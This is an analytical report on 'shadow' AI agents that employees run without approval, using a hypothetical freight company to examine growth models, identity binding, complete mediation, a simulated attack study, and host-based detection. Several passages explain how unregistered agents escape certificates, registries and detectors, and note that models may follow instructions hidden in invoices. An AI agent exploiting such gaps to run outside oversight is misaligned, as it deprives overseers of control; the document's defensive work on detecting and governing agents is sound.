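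Agents are hard to see for a different reason. They can work inside approved systems under an employee's name. If a sales team keeps its customer list in an unapproved cloud database, traffic to that extra system can reveal it, and Cisco's counts relied on such traffic. The analyst's script also contacts a model provider, but it works in the official mailbox and accounting system, whose logs record its actions as hers.

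Some of the older ways of finding shadow IT should still help. Klotz and colleagues list employee surveys, reviews of help desk requests, and scans of the software on employees' machines. A survey might well find the analyst's script, because she isn't hiding it. Help desk requests may be less useful than they were, because the analyst can ask a language model to repair her script, whereas an employee whose home-made database breaks may eventually have to ask the IT department.

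Most of the risks of shadow IT also apply to agents. Klotz and colleagues describe private data leaving the company's control, inconsistent records, duplicated effort, and tools that only one employee understands. The analyst's script could cause all of these. Canale and Soulis describe the risks of unapproved agents as those of shadow IT "amplified by autonomy". These risks include data going to providers that have no contract with the company, a model running commands on a machine that holds credentials, and the lack of any record of which agent did what. An unapproved database mostly does harm when someone relies on bad data in it or breaks into it, whereas an agent can damage good records in an official system during routine work.

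Even if all three comparisons held, the conclusion about remedies would be weaker than it looks, because it is unclear how well those remedies work against shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues note that training may make employees more aware of the risks without reducing their use of unapproved tools, that employees may bypass monitoring, and that bans may have limited effect. They also cite a study in which people who used shadow systems and people who didn't found the official system equally useful. Its researchers concluded that tailoring the official system to users' needs would probably not prevent shadow use. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, given in many papers, that poor official systems cause shadow use.

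### What agents add to macros, scripts and service accounts

Agents are commonly thought to differ from earlier shadow IT because they act instead of just storing data, have their user's privileges, cost almost nothing to build, and in some cases create further tools. An experienced administrator might reply that companies have seen all this before. Spreadsheet macros, which are small programs inside a workbook, can send emails and change files. Scripts run under their authors' logins. Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, let automated jobs run unattended overnight.

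The administrator is right that software taking actions isn't new. The recycling firm's shadow system routed trucks, and Canale and Soulis point out that an administrator's script can connect to a remote service and run commands much as an agent does. An agent differs in how it selects its actions. A macro follows steps that its writer set in advance. If a macro for checking rates encounters an invoice with instructions in small print, it processes them as ordinary text, because its code has no step for carrying them out. The analyst's script passes the same text to a model, which may follow the instructions.

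This also limits what a company can learn from the program after finding it. A reviewer who reads a macro carefully can usually work out what it will do, although errors are easy to miss. If she reads the analyst's forty lines, she can see which tools the model has, but not how it will use them on next week's invoices. She therefore has to focus more on limiting the model's tools and permissions. The shadow IT literature's advice to assess a system's quality after discovery still applies, but a good result is weaker evidence of how the system will behave later.

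Privileges are the least new of the four. Macros and scripts have long run with the rights of the person who starts them, and a service account can have broader rights than any employee. Privileges are still important to Canale and Soulis's argument, because an agent can use them to add software without waiting for the IT department. Many accounts also have more permissions than their owners use. An ordinary script leaves those extra permissions unused because it only touches the systems its author named, while an agent with a command line can try anything the login allows.

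Low cost isn't new either, at least for tools that employees acquire. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) already described free and pay-as-you-go cloud services that employees could use. A spreadsheet costs nothing extra if the employee already has the software. But building anything more complicated used to require skills that most employees lacked, and a language model can now supply many of them. The analyst could describe the script she wanted and have a model write it.

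Canale and Soulis offer evidence that building software has become cheaper. More than 1.1 million public code repositories use a software kit for calling language models, and GitHub's coding agent proposed more than a million code changes in its first five months. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, almost one in three respondents reported that their employer had passed up a software purchase and relied on coding agents to build the product in-house. In one controlled experiment, AI assistance helped programmers finish a well-defined task 55.8% faster, but in another, experienced developers working on code they had maintained for years took 19% longer with AI.

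Canale and Soulis reply that how fast experts maintain software matters less here than the effort needed to make a small tool that is good enough for one person. That seems right, but neither experiment measured that effort for someone like the analyst. The repository figures cover public projects, and the McKinsey respondents described their organisations' decisions, which were presumably approved. It is reasonable to expect employees to build more unapproved tools than before, but nobody has shown how many more.

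Of the ways agents differ from ordinary office programs, their ability to create further tools has the least precedent. An installation script can create a scheduled job, and an administrator's automation can create hundreds of accounts, but both create only what their authors specified, while an agent can create tools that nobody specified, including other agents. This difference could also have the largest consequences. Agents that act, use broad privileges and cost little can make shadow IT more harmful or more plentiful. If they also create more agents, the amount of shadow IT could keep growing after employees stop adding to it.

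### The compounding model

Canale and Soulis use a small mathematical model to show when this would happen. They begin with classic shadow IT in an organisation of N employees. In month t, A(t) of them are adopters, and each adopter acquires κ unapproved tools a month on average. The organisation also loses a share δ of its unapproved tools each month, either because it finds them and phases them out or because people abandon them. If S(t) is the number of unapproved tools, then

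S(t+1) = (1 − δ) S(t) + κ A(t)

Suppose everyone eventually becomes an adopter, so A(t) reaches N. Employees then add κN tools a month, while the number that disappear, δS, rises with the stock. The stock stops growing when the two are equal, at S = κN/δ. For example, if 100 employees each acquire one tool every 20 months (κ = 0.05) and the organisation loses 5% of its tools a month (δ = 0.05), the stock levels off at 100 tools, or one per employee.

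Agents change the equation in two ways. Employees who use them create unapproved artifacts, such as scripts, automations and MCP servers, at a rate ρ that Canale and Soulis take to be much higher than κ. In addition, a fraction φ of the artifacts are themselves agentic, and each agentic artifact creates σ new artifacts a month without a person's involvement. With X(t) as the number of artifacts,

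X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

The product σφ is the average number of new artifacts that each existing artifact produces per month. If one artifact in five is agentic and each of those creates a new artifact every two months, σφ is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. As long as σφ is smaller than δ, the stock still levels off, at ρN/(δ − σφ). When σφ is larger than δ, the stock grows exponentially, even if employees stop creating artifacts, because existing artifacts produce new ones faster than the organisation retires old ones.

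Canale and Soulis illustrate the model with ρ = 0.5, which means each agent user creates one artifact every two months. The table applies their values to a company with 100 employees, all of whom use agents, and 1,000 artifacts at the start of the month. The bottom row is an extra case in which artifacts never reproduce.

| Retirement rate and reproduction rate | Artifacts retired | Created by existing artifacts | Created by agent users | Total a month later |
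|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.05, σφ = 0.10 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1,100 |
| δ = 0.15, σφ = 0.10 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| δ = 0.05, σφ = 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

With a retirement rate of 5%, the company gains 100 artifacts in the first month. As the stock grows, the 50 artifacts that agent users create each month become a smaller share of it, and the growth rate falls towards 5% a month. At that rate, the stock doubles about every 14 months.

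If the company raises its retirement rate to 15%, the total stays at 1,000, or 10 artifacts per employee, which is still ten times the classic level in the paper's illustration. Canale and Soulis therefore argue that retiring artifacts is not enough by itself. A company can also offer approved alternatives so that fewer employees use unapproved agents, restrict which programs and MCP servers can run, and limit automations that call a model. They also argue for detection, because a company can't deliberately retire an artifact it hasn't found.

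In the bottom row, with no reproduction and the original retirement rate of 5%, the stock still settles at 10 artifacts per employee, ten times the classic level. This increase comes from easier building alone, which is the less speculative part of the argument. A company that doubts agents will ever produce many other agents still has reason to worry about the number of scripts its employees create, if ρ is anywhere near the value in the example.

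If σφ is 0.10 and 5% of artifacts are retired each month, an artifact lasts 20 months on average and produces an average of two more, so the stock grows. If 15% are retired each month, an artifact lasts less than seven months on average and produces about two-thirds of another, which isn't enough to replace it.

### What the model cannot show

Canale and Soulis chose all of these values to illustrate the model's behaviour and do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They have no measurement of σ, and they acknowledge that the growing use of tools that take actions doesn't show that the things agents create go on to create others. If σ is close to zero in practice, the exponential case never arises.

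The model is also linear, which means that each artifact produces new ones at the same rate however many already exist. This assumption leads to exponential growth above the threshold. Canale and Soulis note that growth in a real company would be limited by factors such as computing budgets, employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating. The analyst has a limited number of billing disputes, for example, and a tenth script for checking them would be of little use to her.

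The model also simplifies retirement by using a single rate for every artifact and treating abandonment as one form of retirement. This makes sense for a spreadsheet, which does nothing after people stop opening it. A scheduled agent can keep running after everyone has forgotten it, so abandonment may remove agents more slowly than it removes older tools. But many agents need a paid account with a model provider and a working login, and they stop when either lapses. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

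The model also gives every artifact equal weight, so a script that renames files adds as much to the stock as an agent that can edit suppliers' bank details. A company's artifacts could become more dangerous without increasing in number, or their number could grow rapidly with little effect on risk. Because the threshold concerns only quantity, a security team can't use it to decide which artifacts to deal with first.

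Fast growth wouldn't show that a company had crossed the threshold either. Cisco reported that the use of public cloud services grew by 112% in the year before January 2016. That is about 6.5% a month, which is faster than the long-run rate in the exponential example. This growth didn't require cloud services to create other cloud services. Any popular new technology can grow this quickly while people are still adopting it. If Calder found twice as many unapproved scripts as a year earlier, it would need to count separately the scripts that employees had asked for and those that agents had created unprompted. It would then have to follow the unprompted scripts for some months and count what those scripts produced.

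## Why binding approved models does not keep out unapproved ones

Finding unapproved scripts one at a time is slow, but making approval impossible to fake would not stop them from running. Several designs try to prevent faked approval by binding an agent's identity to its model, tools or configuration. If Calder Freight bound its invoice agent this way, the analyst's script would still start at seven the next morning.

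### What each kind of binding catches

An ordinary certificate stays valid when an agent gains new tools, for example through MCP or a plugin marketplace. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that becomes invalid when this happens. The issuer lists every tool the agent has, with its name, version, permissions and a hash of its source code, and hashes the list. The certificate contains this hash, the agent's public key, an expiry date, its model's provider, name and version, and limits on what the agent may do.

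When the agent asks for something sensitive, such as a database password, a verifier goes through four steps:

1. It checks that the agent's chain of certificates begins with an authority it trusts, that every signature is valid, and that the limits get tighter at each link.
2. It hashes the list of tools the agent has now and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. It checks that the agent's limits allow access to a credential this sensitive.
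4. It checks whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

If any step fails, the verifier refuses. In Zhou's basic version, verification takes about 97 microseconds.

Suppose an agent certified to write code and run tests acquires a web browser. Its name and key stay the same, but the hash of its tool list changes, so the verifier refuses access until someone authorises the new set. The verifier also detects when someone replaces a tool's code but keeps the old name and version, provided the source code is available. For closed-source tools, Zhou's design hashes the tool's public description, and a supplier could change what the tool does without changing that description.

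The list of tools doesn't help if someone swaps the model, because the certificate records only the model's name and version. Zhou suggests either special hardware that attests to the model or replay, in which a verifier reruns recorded requests on the declared model and compares the answers. A single replay proves little, but many replays can put a limit on how different a substitute could be. If a substitute would give a noticeably different answer to a share ε of requests, it passes n randomly chosen replays with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier accepts a probability α of being fooled, then n clean replays imply that

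ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5% and 100 clean replays, the substitute could differ from the approved model on at most about 3% of requests. Replay works better for some models than for others because models differ in how consistently they answer the same request. Zhou found that this consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers.

SPIRE's short-lived certificates bind an identity to a running program. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a central server keeps a registry of identities and the conditions that a program must meet to receive each one. Every machine also needs a helper program. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent, although it has nothing to do with language models.)

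A program first calls the helper on its own machine. According to the security vendor Evertrust, the program presents no credentials when it does so. The helper gets the calling process and its user account from the operating system, and looks up further properties, such as a hash of the container image (the package that holds the program and the files it needs). If these properties match the conditions for an identity, the server signs a certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get another program's certificate just by requesting it.

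If Calder includes the image's hash among the conditions, SPIRE will detect when someone replaces the packaged program, but not when something outside the package changes. The invoice agent gets its model from a provider over the network, so the model could change while the package stayed the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE, the standard behind SPIRE, attests to the machine or container that is running and not to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

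Another proposal, which Otsuka and colleagues describe, is to put a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that the hash is only a statement that an outside issuer vouches for. An attacker who took over the issuer could have it approve a different model, with no check on the running agent to reveal the swap. They would add a behavioural fingerprint, which compares the agent's performance over time with what its registered model should produce.

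A registered hash reveals a swap only if somebody hashes the model that is running. Calder can do this for a downloadable model on its own server. But the invoice agent uses a commercial provider's model, and Calder has never had a copy of the weights to hash. It can record the model's name and version, but it has to trust the provider to run that model.

The table compares what these designs would catch at Calder.

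| What happens | Zhou's certificate | SPIRE | Registered model hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered agent gains a tool | Caught | Caught only if the change alters a property that SPIRE checks | Missed |
| Someone changes a tool's code but keeps its name | Caught if the source code is available | Caught only if the tool is in the checked package | Missed |
| Someone swaps the model | Needs replay or special hardware | Caught only if the model is in the checked package | Caught if someone hashes the running model |
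| An unregistered script never asks for an identity | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### From "approved if it presents a credential" to "approved if it runs"

The last row of the table is the same for every design because they all support the same kind of conclusion, which is that whatever presents this credential is the system the company approved. A company that worries about shadow agents wants a different conclusion, that everything running on its systems is approved. The reasoning would have to go like this:

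- If an agent presents a valid credential, it is approved.
- If an agent runs, it presents a valid credential.
- Therefore, if an agent runs, it is approved.

Binding establishes the opening premise but not the middle one, that no agent can run without a credential. That depends on how the company has set up its machines and services. A weaker version would be enough, in which an agent can run without a credential but can't reach anything that matters until it presents one. Without either version, the conclusion doesn't follow. Better cryptography doesn't change this, because a longer key or a shorter expiry date makes it harder to impersonate the invoice agent, which the analyst's script isn't trying to do.

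*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it is authorised to use the object it names. This definition has the same limit, because it leaves open whether anyone can use the object without a ticket.

Zhou's threat model includes an attacker who creates rogue agents with fresh keys. If one of these agents asked the verifier for a database password, the verifier would reject the request at the first step because no trusted authority issued the agent's certificate. But none of the twelve attacks on Zhou's list involves an agent that gets what it needs without asking the verifier. The analyst's script already has her login and an API key that she bought herself. Keeping every useful credential behind Zhou's verifier would stop the script, but the protection would come from where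 Calder kept its credentials, not from what its certificates contained.

When a system reports that it has verified every agent, it is easy to conclude wrongly that no unapproved agents are running. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole. They called security a negative requirement, because the aim is to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving success requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. A valid signature is evidence only about the agent it belongs to, so no number of valid signatures can show that there are no other agents.

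### Forty agents and twelve scripts

Suppose Calder's registry grows to 40 agents. Every morning the control plane requests attestation from each agent, and all 40 pass, so the security team's dashboard shows 100%. But employees have also written 12 scripts like the analyst's, which can't fail attestation because they never go through it.

The dashboard shows the pass rate, which is 100% because all 40 agents that the control plane checked passed. Coverage, the share of all running agents that the control plane knows about, is 77% (40 out of 52). The two figures can change independently, even in opposite directions.

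| Situation | Pass rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 registered agents pass and 12 scripts are unknown | 40/40 = 100% | 40/52 = 77% |
| Someone tampers with one registered agent | 39/40 = 97.5% | 40/52 = 77% |
| Employees write 12 more scripts | 40/40 = 100% | 40/64 = 62.5% |
| Calder registers the original 12 scripts, and 3 of them fail | 49/52 = 94% | 52/52 = 100% |

In the bottom row, Calder has found all of its shadow agents and learned that three need work. It is in a much better position than before, but its dashboard looks worse. If the company judges its security team by the pass rate, the team has a reason not to look for scripts.

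The example also assumes the number 52, which nobody at Calder would know. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) deals with a similar problem in records of what agents do. An agent that records its own actions produces a self-report, which is useful but not guaranteed to be complete, because the agent might leave something out. Hashing and signing make the records hard to alter later, but they can't recover an event that nobody recorded. Calder's dashboard is in effect a collection of well-authenticated self-reports, so it can be incomplete even if every report in it is accurate.

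Brömme proposes a simple ratio for checking how complete a set of records is:

C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of events that should have produced a record, and M is the number of those with a validated record. Brömme mainly warns against inferring N_expected from the records an organisation already has, because any event without a record is then missing from both M and N_expected. If Calder took its number of agents from the registry, N_expected would be 40 and C would be 1 no matter how many scripts employees wrote.

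The denominator therefore has to come from somewhere else. For events inside a known process, a company can often work out the denominator from its own rules. If Calder requires a clerk to approve every payment, then 3,000 payments should have 3,000 approvals, and 2,990 approvals means ten are missing. Calder has no comparable rule for how many scripts its employees should have written. The official number is zero, and Calder can only estimate the real one by looking for agents in ways that don't depend on the registry.

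A partial search only partly corrects the coverage figure. If a staff survey uncovered 5 of the 12 scripts, Calder would put its total at 45 agents and its coverage at 89%, which is closer to the truth than 100% but still 12 percentage points too high. Brömme says that even a ratio of 1 does not prove completeness, because the ratio's value as evidence depends on how good and how independent the expected number is.

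Some of the methods that Brömme lists for improving confidence also work better for registered agents than for shadow agents. Sequence counters number each record, so if the invoice agent failed to log an action, an auditor would see a gap between record 41 and record 43. The analyst's script never had a place in the sequence and leaves no gap. A gateway's logs give an independent account of what passed through the gateway, but the script doesn't use it. (Brömme's paper is conceptual and doesn't test the ratio in a working system.)

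### Complete mediation

Computer scientists identified the missing premise long before there were agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that studied how to do this safely. The usual defence at the time was to protect the computer and its users from outsiders with locked rooms, vetted staff and secure communication lines. The panel instead assumed that the attacker was already inside, with a valid account and permission to write programs. Calder's analyst is in the same position, although she means no harm.

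The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

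The panel wanted a mechanism that people could analyse because it did not think attempted break-ins could settle whether a system was secure. Every known team that had tried to break into a computer system had succeeded. Anderson notes that a failed attempt would have shown only that the team found no flaw. Similarly, a security team that looks for shadow agents and finds none has not shown that none exist.

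Binding leaves out the premise that corresponds to "always invoked". According to Anderson, if a system suspends the monitor for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must resist tampering and be small enough to analyse.

His example is the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print something, the program had to call the operating system, which ran mostly with that restriction switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and several teams had already broken into it.

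Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included complete mediation, which closely matches Anderson's "always invoked", in their list of design principles. The list also included fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless there is a reason to allow it. A control plane that looks for bad agents only among those registered with it has the opposite default, since it leaves unregistered agents alone.

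Checking each tool call, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, works for Calder's invoice agent, which can reach invoices and payments only through the gateway. But the gateway doesn't give Calder complete mediation for its accounting system, because a script can also get in with an employee's login. The accounting system does check the script's requests against the analyst's permissions, so the access isn't unchecked in the original 1970s sense. Complete mediation is always relative to a particular rule, though, and the accounting system's rule covers users' permissions without any check for agents.

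Anderson's reasoning about exceptions implies that Calder should treat every program that can use an employee's login as part of its security apparatus. The analyst's script is fairly small, at forty lines, but the model that chooses the script's actions is large, and no one at Calder can analyse it completely.

Complete mediation has also proved hard to achieve. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that some of the principles, such as giving each program the fewest permissions it needs, had become staples of information security, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A company that plans to rely on complete mediation for agents shouldn't assume that its other systems already have it.

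### A simulation of required identity

An experiment in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) shows how much depends on requiring a credential. The researchers simulated a federation of eight organisations modelled on universities, each with five agents, for admissions, financial aid, the registrar, advising and outside contact. They attacked the federation in 14 ways, switching on checks one group at a time. They ran most attacks 75 times, three times for each combination of five wordings and five language models. A panel of five other model instances judged whether each attack had been stopped.

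In the most relevant attack, an outsider with no account or credentials asks the contact agent for a student's grades. With no defence, the attack failed in 20% of trials, and only because the model happened to refuse. When the researchers required every request to be signed with a known type of key, the system rejected the outsider's request every time, before it reached any model.

Issuing more certificates to the legitimate agents would not have produced this result, because the outsider wasn't one of them and didn't claim to be. An attack with an expired certificate shows the same point. The undefended system did not check expiry dates, and it stopped the attack in only 54% of trials. After the researchers added a date check, it stopped the attack in every trial.

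The table gives results for several attacks, before and after Nguyen and Husain switched on the checks meant to address them. The last row compares having no defence with having all the blocking checks on, because none of them targets that attack.

| Attack | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an authority outside the federation | 56% | 100% |
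| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% |
| Tool replaced with a malicious version | 81% | 100% |
| Agent's own instructions altered | 27% | 100% |
| Request to process an old transaction again | 15% | 75% |
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

Binding serves its intended purpose here. The substituted model worked normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the substitution, and no trial detected it until the system compared the running model with the approved one. The check for the repeated transaction missed some cases because it relies on a transaction number in the agent's request to the database, and some models left the number out.

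The 100% for the outsider was predictable from the code, since the program refuses every request without a key. The 20% had to be measured, and it is a little shaky. Some model calls in those runs returned empty replies because of errors or rate limits, and the judges may have scored them anyway. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. Still, the 20% would have to be very wrong before anyone would want to rely on a model's own judgement to keep strangers out.

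A larger limitation here is that the researchers built complete mediation into the simulation. Each agent has a private database, and another office can get the data only by asking that agent. Only the contact agent can communicate with other organisations. No employee can log in to the database directly, and nobody has a spreadsheet of last year's grades on a laptop. The experiment therefore shows what a compulsory check achieves once every path leads to it, but not how hard it would be for a real university, or for Calder, to reach that point.

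Even in the simulation, the checks don't cover every step. The system checks a caller's key and certificate only once, when a request enters the federation. When the request moves on to another organisation, the only entry check is whether that organisation has been expelled, although the rules on database access still apply. The machine that runs the agent also reports its own measurements, so the attestation results are reliable only if it reports them accurately.

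Such checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. All of them together took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, while a call to a model usually takes seconds. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

### Making the check compulsory

If binding fails to exclude unapproved agents only because they can avoid presenting a credential, a company could force them to present one. It could enforce this on the machine where an agent runs, at the resource the agent tries to use, or in the chip that runs the model.

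A company can keep out unapproved software by setting its machines to refuse anything without an accepted signature. On a laptop that strictly enforces this rule, the analyst could not start her script, even if Calder did not know she had written it. But the rule must cover scripts as well as the programs that run them. Calder has probably approved Python, and if the laptop checks only Python's signature, it will run whatever file the analyst gives it.

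Calder's developers write and run unsigned code all day, so the company would have to either sign that code as they write it or exempt their machines, and Anderson's point about exceptions applies to exempted machines. The accepted signature may also belong to someone other than Calder. When a vendor adds an agent to software Calder already uses, the update carries the vendor's valid signature.

If Calder placed the same kind of rule at the accounting system instead, what ran on the laptop would matter less. The system could refuse any caller without a registered identity, as the simulated universities did. For a service that only agents use, such as the tool that drafts payments for the invoice agent, this should keep shadow agents out almost completely.

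However, the accounting system also has to serve people, and the analyst's script logs in as the analyst. Anderson states that the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times. A program that uses a person's login violates that assumption while following all the monitor's rules.

The results of the university simulation are consistent with this. In one attack, a staff member asked to export every financial aid record. The undefended system stopped it in 96% of trials, mostly because models refused. Requiring an identity, which a staff member already has, brought no improvement. The figure fell to 87%, a change that Nguyen and Husain attribute to noise.

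Better credentials for people would help to some extent. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that work only with a private key held by the legitimate program and that require a fresh signature for each request. A thief who copies such a token can't use it. But the analyst's script runs on her laptop under her account, where it may well be able to use the same key as her other programs.

Calder could go further and require her to touch a physical security key before any change to a supplier's bank details. The script could then no longer make that change by itself. But requiring a touch every time she opened an invoice would be impractical, so the script would continue to read them.

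The third proposal is for chips that won't run unapproved models. Suppose every chip in Calder's servers would load a model only if a trusted authority had signed its hash. If someone replaced a model's weights on one of those servers, the replacement wouldn't start. The chips would also need some way to detect that a computation is a language model, since the arithmetic is much the same as in other programs. Suppose engineers solved this too.

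Binding would not affect the analyst's script, because its model runs on the provider's chips. More importantly, the model might be one that Calder has approved, even the same one the invoice agent uses. The script is a shadow agent because nobody approved this combination of model, loop, tools and login, and the control plane can't stop it. An authority that approves models doesn't see that combination. Even under a worldwide rule that only approved models may run, people could still build unapproved agents from approved models, which is probably how most people would build them anyway.

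Each proposal works within a domain, meaning the machines, services or chips on which its check is compulsory. Companies can combine the proposals. If Calder enforced signatures on all its laptops and required registered identities for all its agent tools, the analyst would have to find another way to run her script. She could still do so using machines or services outside the domain.

SPIRE covers only machines that have its helper program installed, and any check that needs software on the machine has the same limit. Such checks do not cover a contractor's laptop, a server rented on a personal credit card, or an employee's home computer. If the accounting system accepts logins from these machines, an agent there can use the analyst's login without being subject to the rule about signed software. Designers of identity systems sometimes exclude this problem deliberately. Ramil and colleagues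 assume an open network and leave threats such as stolen employee credentials to other defences, which is sensible provided that those defences actually handle them.

Data that has already left the domain is even harder to control. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss attempts to control information after its release, using the example of a person who gives income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that few computer systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete. A system checks access when somebody opens the original, so a copy can be opened elsewhere without that check.

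Suppose the analyst emails herself 300 disputed invoices to work on over the weekend. At home, she gives them to an agent on her own computer, which reads them and compares the rates. This agent is a shadow agent because it works on Calder's data, unlike the one that plans her holidays. It needs no login, certificate or connection to Calder. Calder's checks last applied when she sent the email, before any agent was involved.

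## What an unregistered agent reveals about itself

A company can't rely on unregistered agents to identify themselves, so it has to find them from the traces they leave. Several proposals for making agents visible, such as agent identifiers and activity logs, depend on the agent carrying the identifier or running on infrastructure that keeps the log. Canale and Soulis point out that shadow agents do neither. But an agent still has to run as a program somewhere, contact a model and use its tools, and each of these can leave traces in records that computers and services keep for other reasons.

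### Six layers of traces

Canale and Soulis sort the traces an agent leaves on a Windows computer into six layers. They developed the list while building Agent Detector, a free program that looks for agents on company laptops, so it reflects what such a program can read and may omit other traces.

Software identity covers the details that identify the program, such as its file name, its folder and the publisher who signed it. Runtime structure covers what the program is doing now, including the command that started it and any programs it has launched. To run commands, an agent often launches a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

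The network layer consists of open connections, the program that owns each one and the service at the other end. Windows lists the service's numeric address but not its name. To find the name, Agent Detector checks which names the machine has looked up recently and compares them with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. The service can often be identified only while the lookup is on record, because many providers share addresses with unrelated websites, and the machine deletes the record within minutes. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses dedicated to its API, so a connection to one of them is good evidence at any time that a program is using that API.

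Installation covers code editor and browser extensions, packages for languages such as Python, and Windows' records of installed programs. Configuration covers settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and variables that hold an API key or the address where an agent sends its requests. If that address isn't in the catalogue, the agent may be using an unknown relay. History covers Windows' records of programs that ran earlier and the dates when an agent's folders last changed.

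The table compares the evidence that Canale and Soulis collected on one workstation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for a short Python script they wrote to act like an agent.

| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A program file in a recognised folder | None, because the running program is Python |
| Runtime structure | Two kinds of command shell | One command shell |
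| Network | A connection to Anthropic's API | A connection to Anthropic's API |
| Installation | An editor extension, a package and a launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent changes in its project folder | None |

The workstation belonged to one of the researchers, who had Claude Code installed for his own work, so a fresh installation might have left less history. This doesn't affect the contrast in the other layers. Neither of the script's two traces is unusual by itself, since many programs start a command shell and simple chat programs also connect to model providers.

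The analyst's script at Calder would sometimes leave even less evidence. It searches her mailbox and looks up accounting records from inside Python, and it starts a shell only to convert scanned documents. On a morning without scans, a detector would find only a connection, and only while the script was running. Agent Detector would miss her API key, because the key is in the third line of the script, not in an environment variable, and the tool doesn't read the contents of files, partly to protect employees' privacy.

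Her script does leave one trace outside the six layers. She scheduled it, so Windows Task Scheduler has an entry that names the file and stays there all day. From it, Calder could learn that a Python file runs at seven every weekday, but not that the file calls a model.

### From packaged products to a text file

The table lists the nine classes in Canale and Soulis's taxonomy, ordered roughly from packaged products to agents that exist only as a text file. It shows how much evidence each class usually leaves in three of the layers. "Weak" means a secondary or occasional signal.

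| Class | Examples | Software identity | Installation | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, the ChatGPT desktop app | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Strong | Strong | Strong |
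| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Assistants inside ordinary code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | None | Strong | None |
| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, self-hosted relays | Weak | Weak | None |
| Home-made agents | The analyst's script | None | None | None |

In practice, one agent can leave the traces of several classes. Claude Code, for example, can run inside an ordinary code editor, start MCP servers and reach its model through an aggregator.

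Companies usually build their software inventories from installation records and files on disk. This works well for the classes at the top of the table. Product-less agents, at the bottom, have no installer, brand or signature. Calder's inventory would list Python on the analyst's laptop, and that entry would look the same whether she had written no agents or twenty. If she had used a provider's software kit for calling its model, the inventory might list that too. That entry would show that programs on the laptop could call a model, but not that any did.

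A longer list of products wouldn't solve this. Agent Detector's catalogue has signatures for 39 tools, and Canale and Soulis say it was already incomplete when they wrote their paper. OpenClaw, for example, appeared after they designed the catalogue. Once a product is known, somebody can write a signature that finds it on every machine, but a signature for the analyst's script would find only her script. Calder could write that signature only after finding the script some other way.

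### Behavioural twins

If an agent has no name to look for, a security team could look for its behaviour instead. Security products have long caught unknown malware this way, for example by detecting when a document editor starts a command shell. Agents keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages, but Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern isn't enough to separate them from ordinary software.

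A detector can observe an unregistered agent's identity and its behaviour. Identity here means any text that names a particular piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a package or a web address. Behaviour is everything else a detector can observe, including which programs start which others, what they do to files, and the number, timing and size of their connections. A generic name such as Python counts as behaviour because it shows what kind of program is running but not which product.

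Let β(p) be the observable behaviour of a program p and ι(p) its identities. Programs a and b are behavioural twins when

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector f that uses only behaviour receives the same input from both programs, so it must give the same answer:

f(a) = f(b)

If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this is trivial. Its importance depends on how common such pairs are, and they are easy to make. One of their test agents is a Python script that contacts Anthropic's API every five seconds and sends a command to an open shell each time. Its non-agent counterpart is the same script, except that it contacts the public catalogue of Python packages instead.

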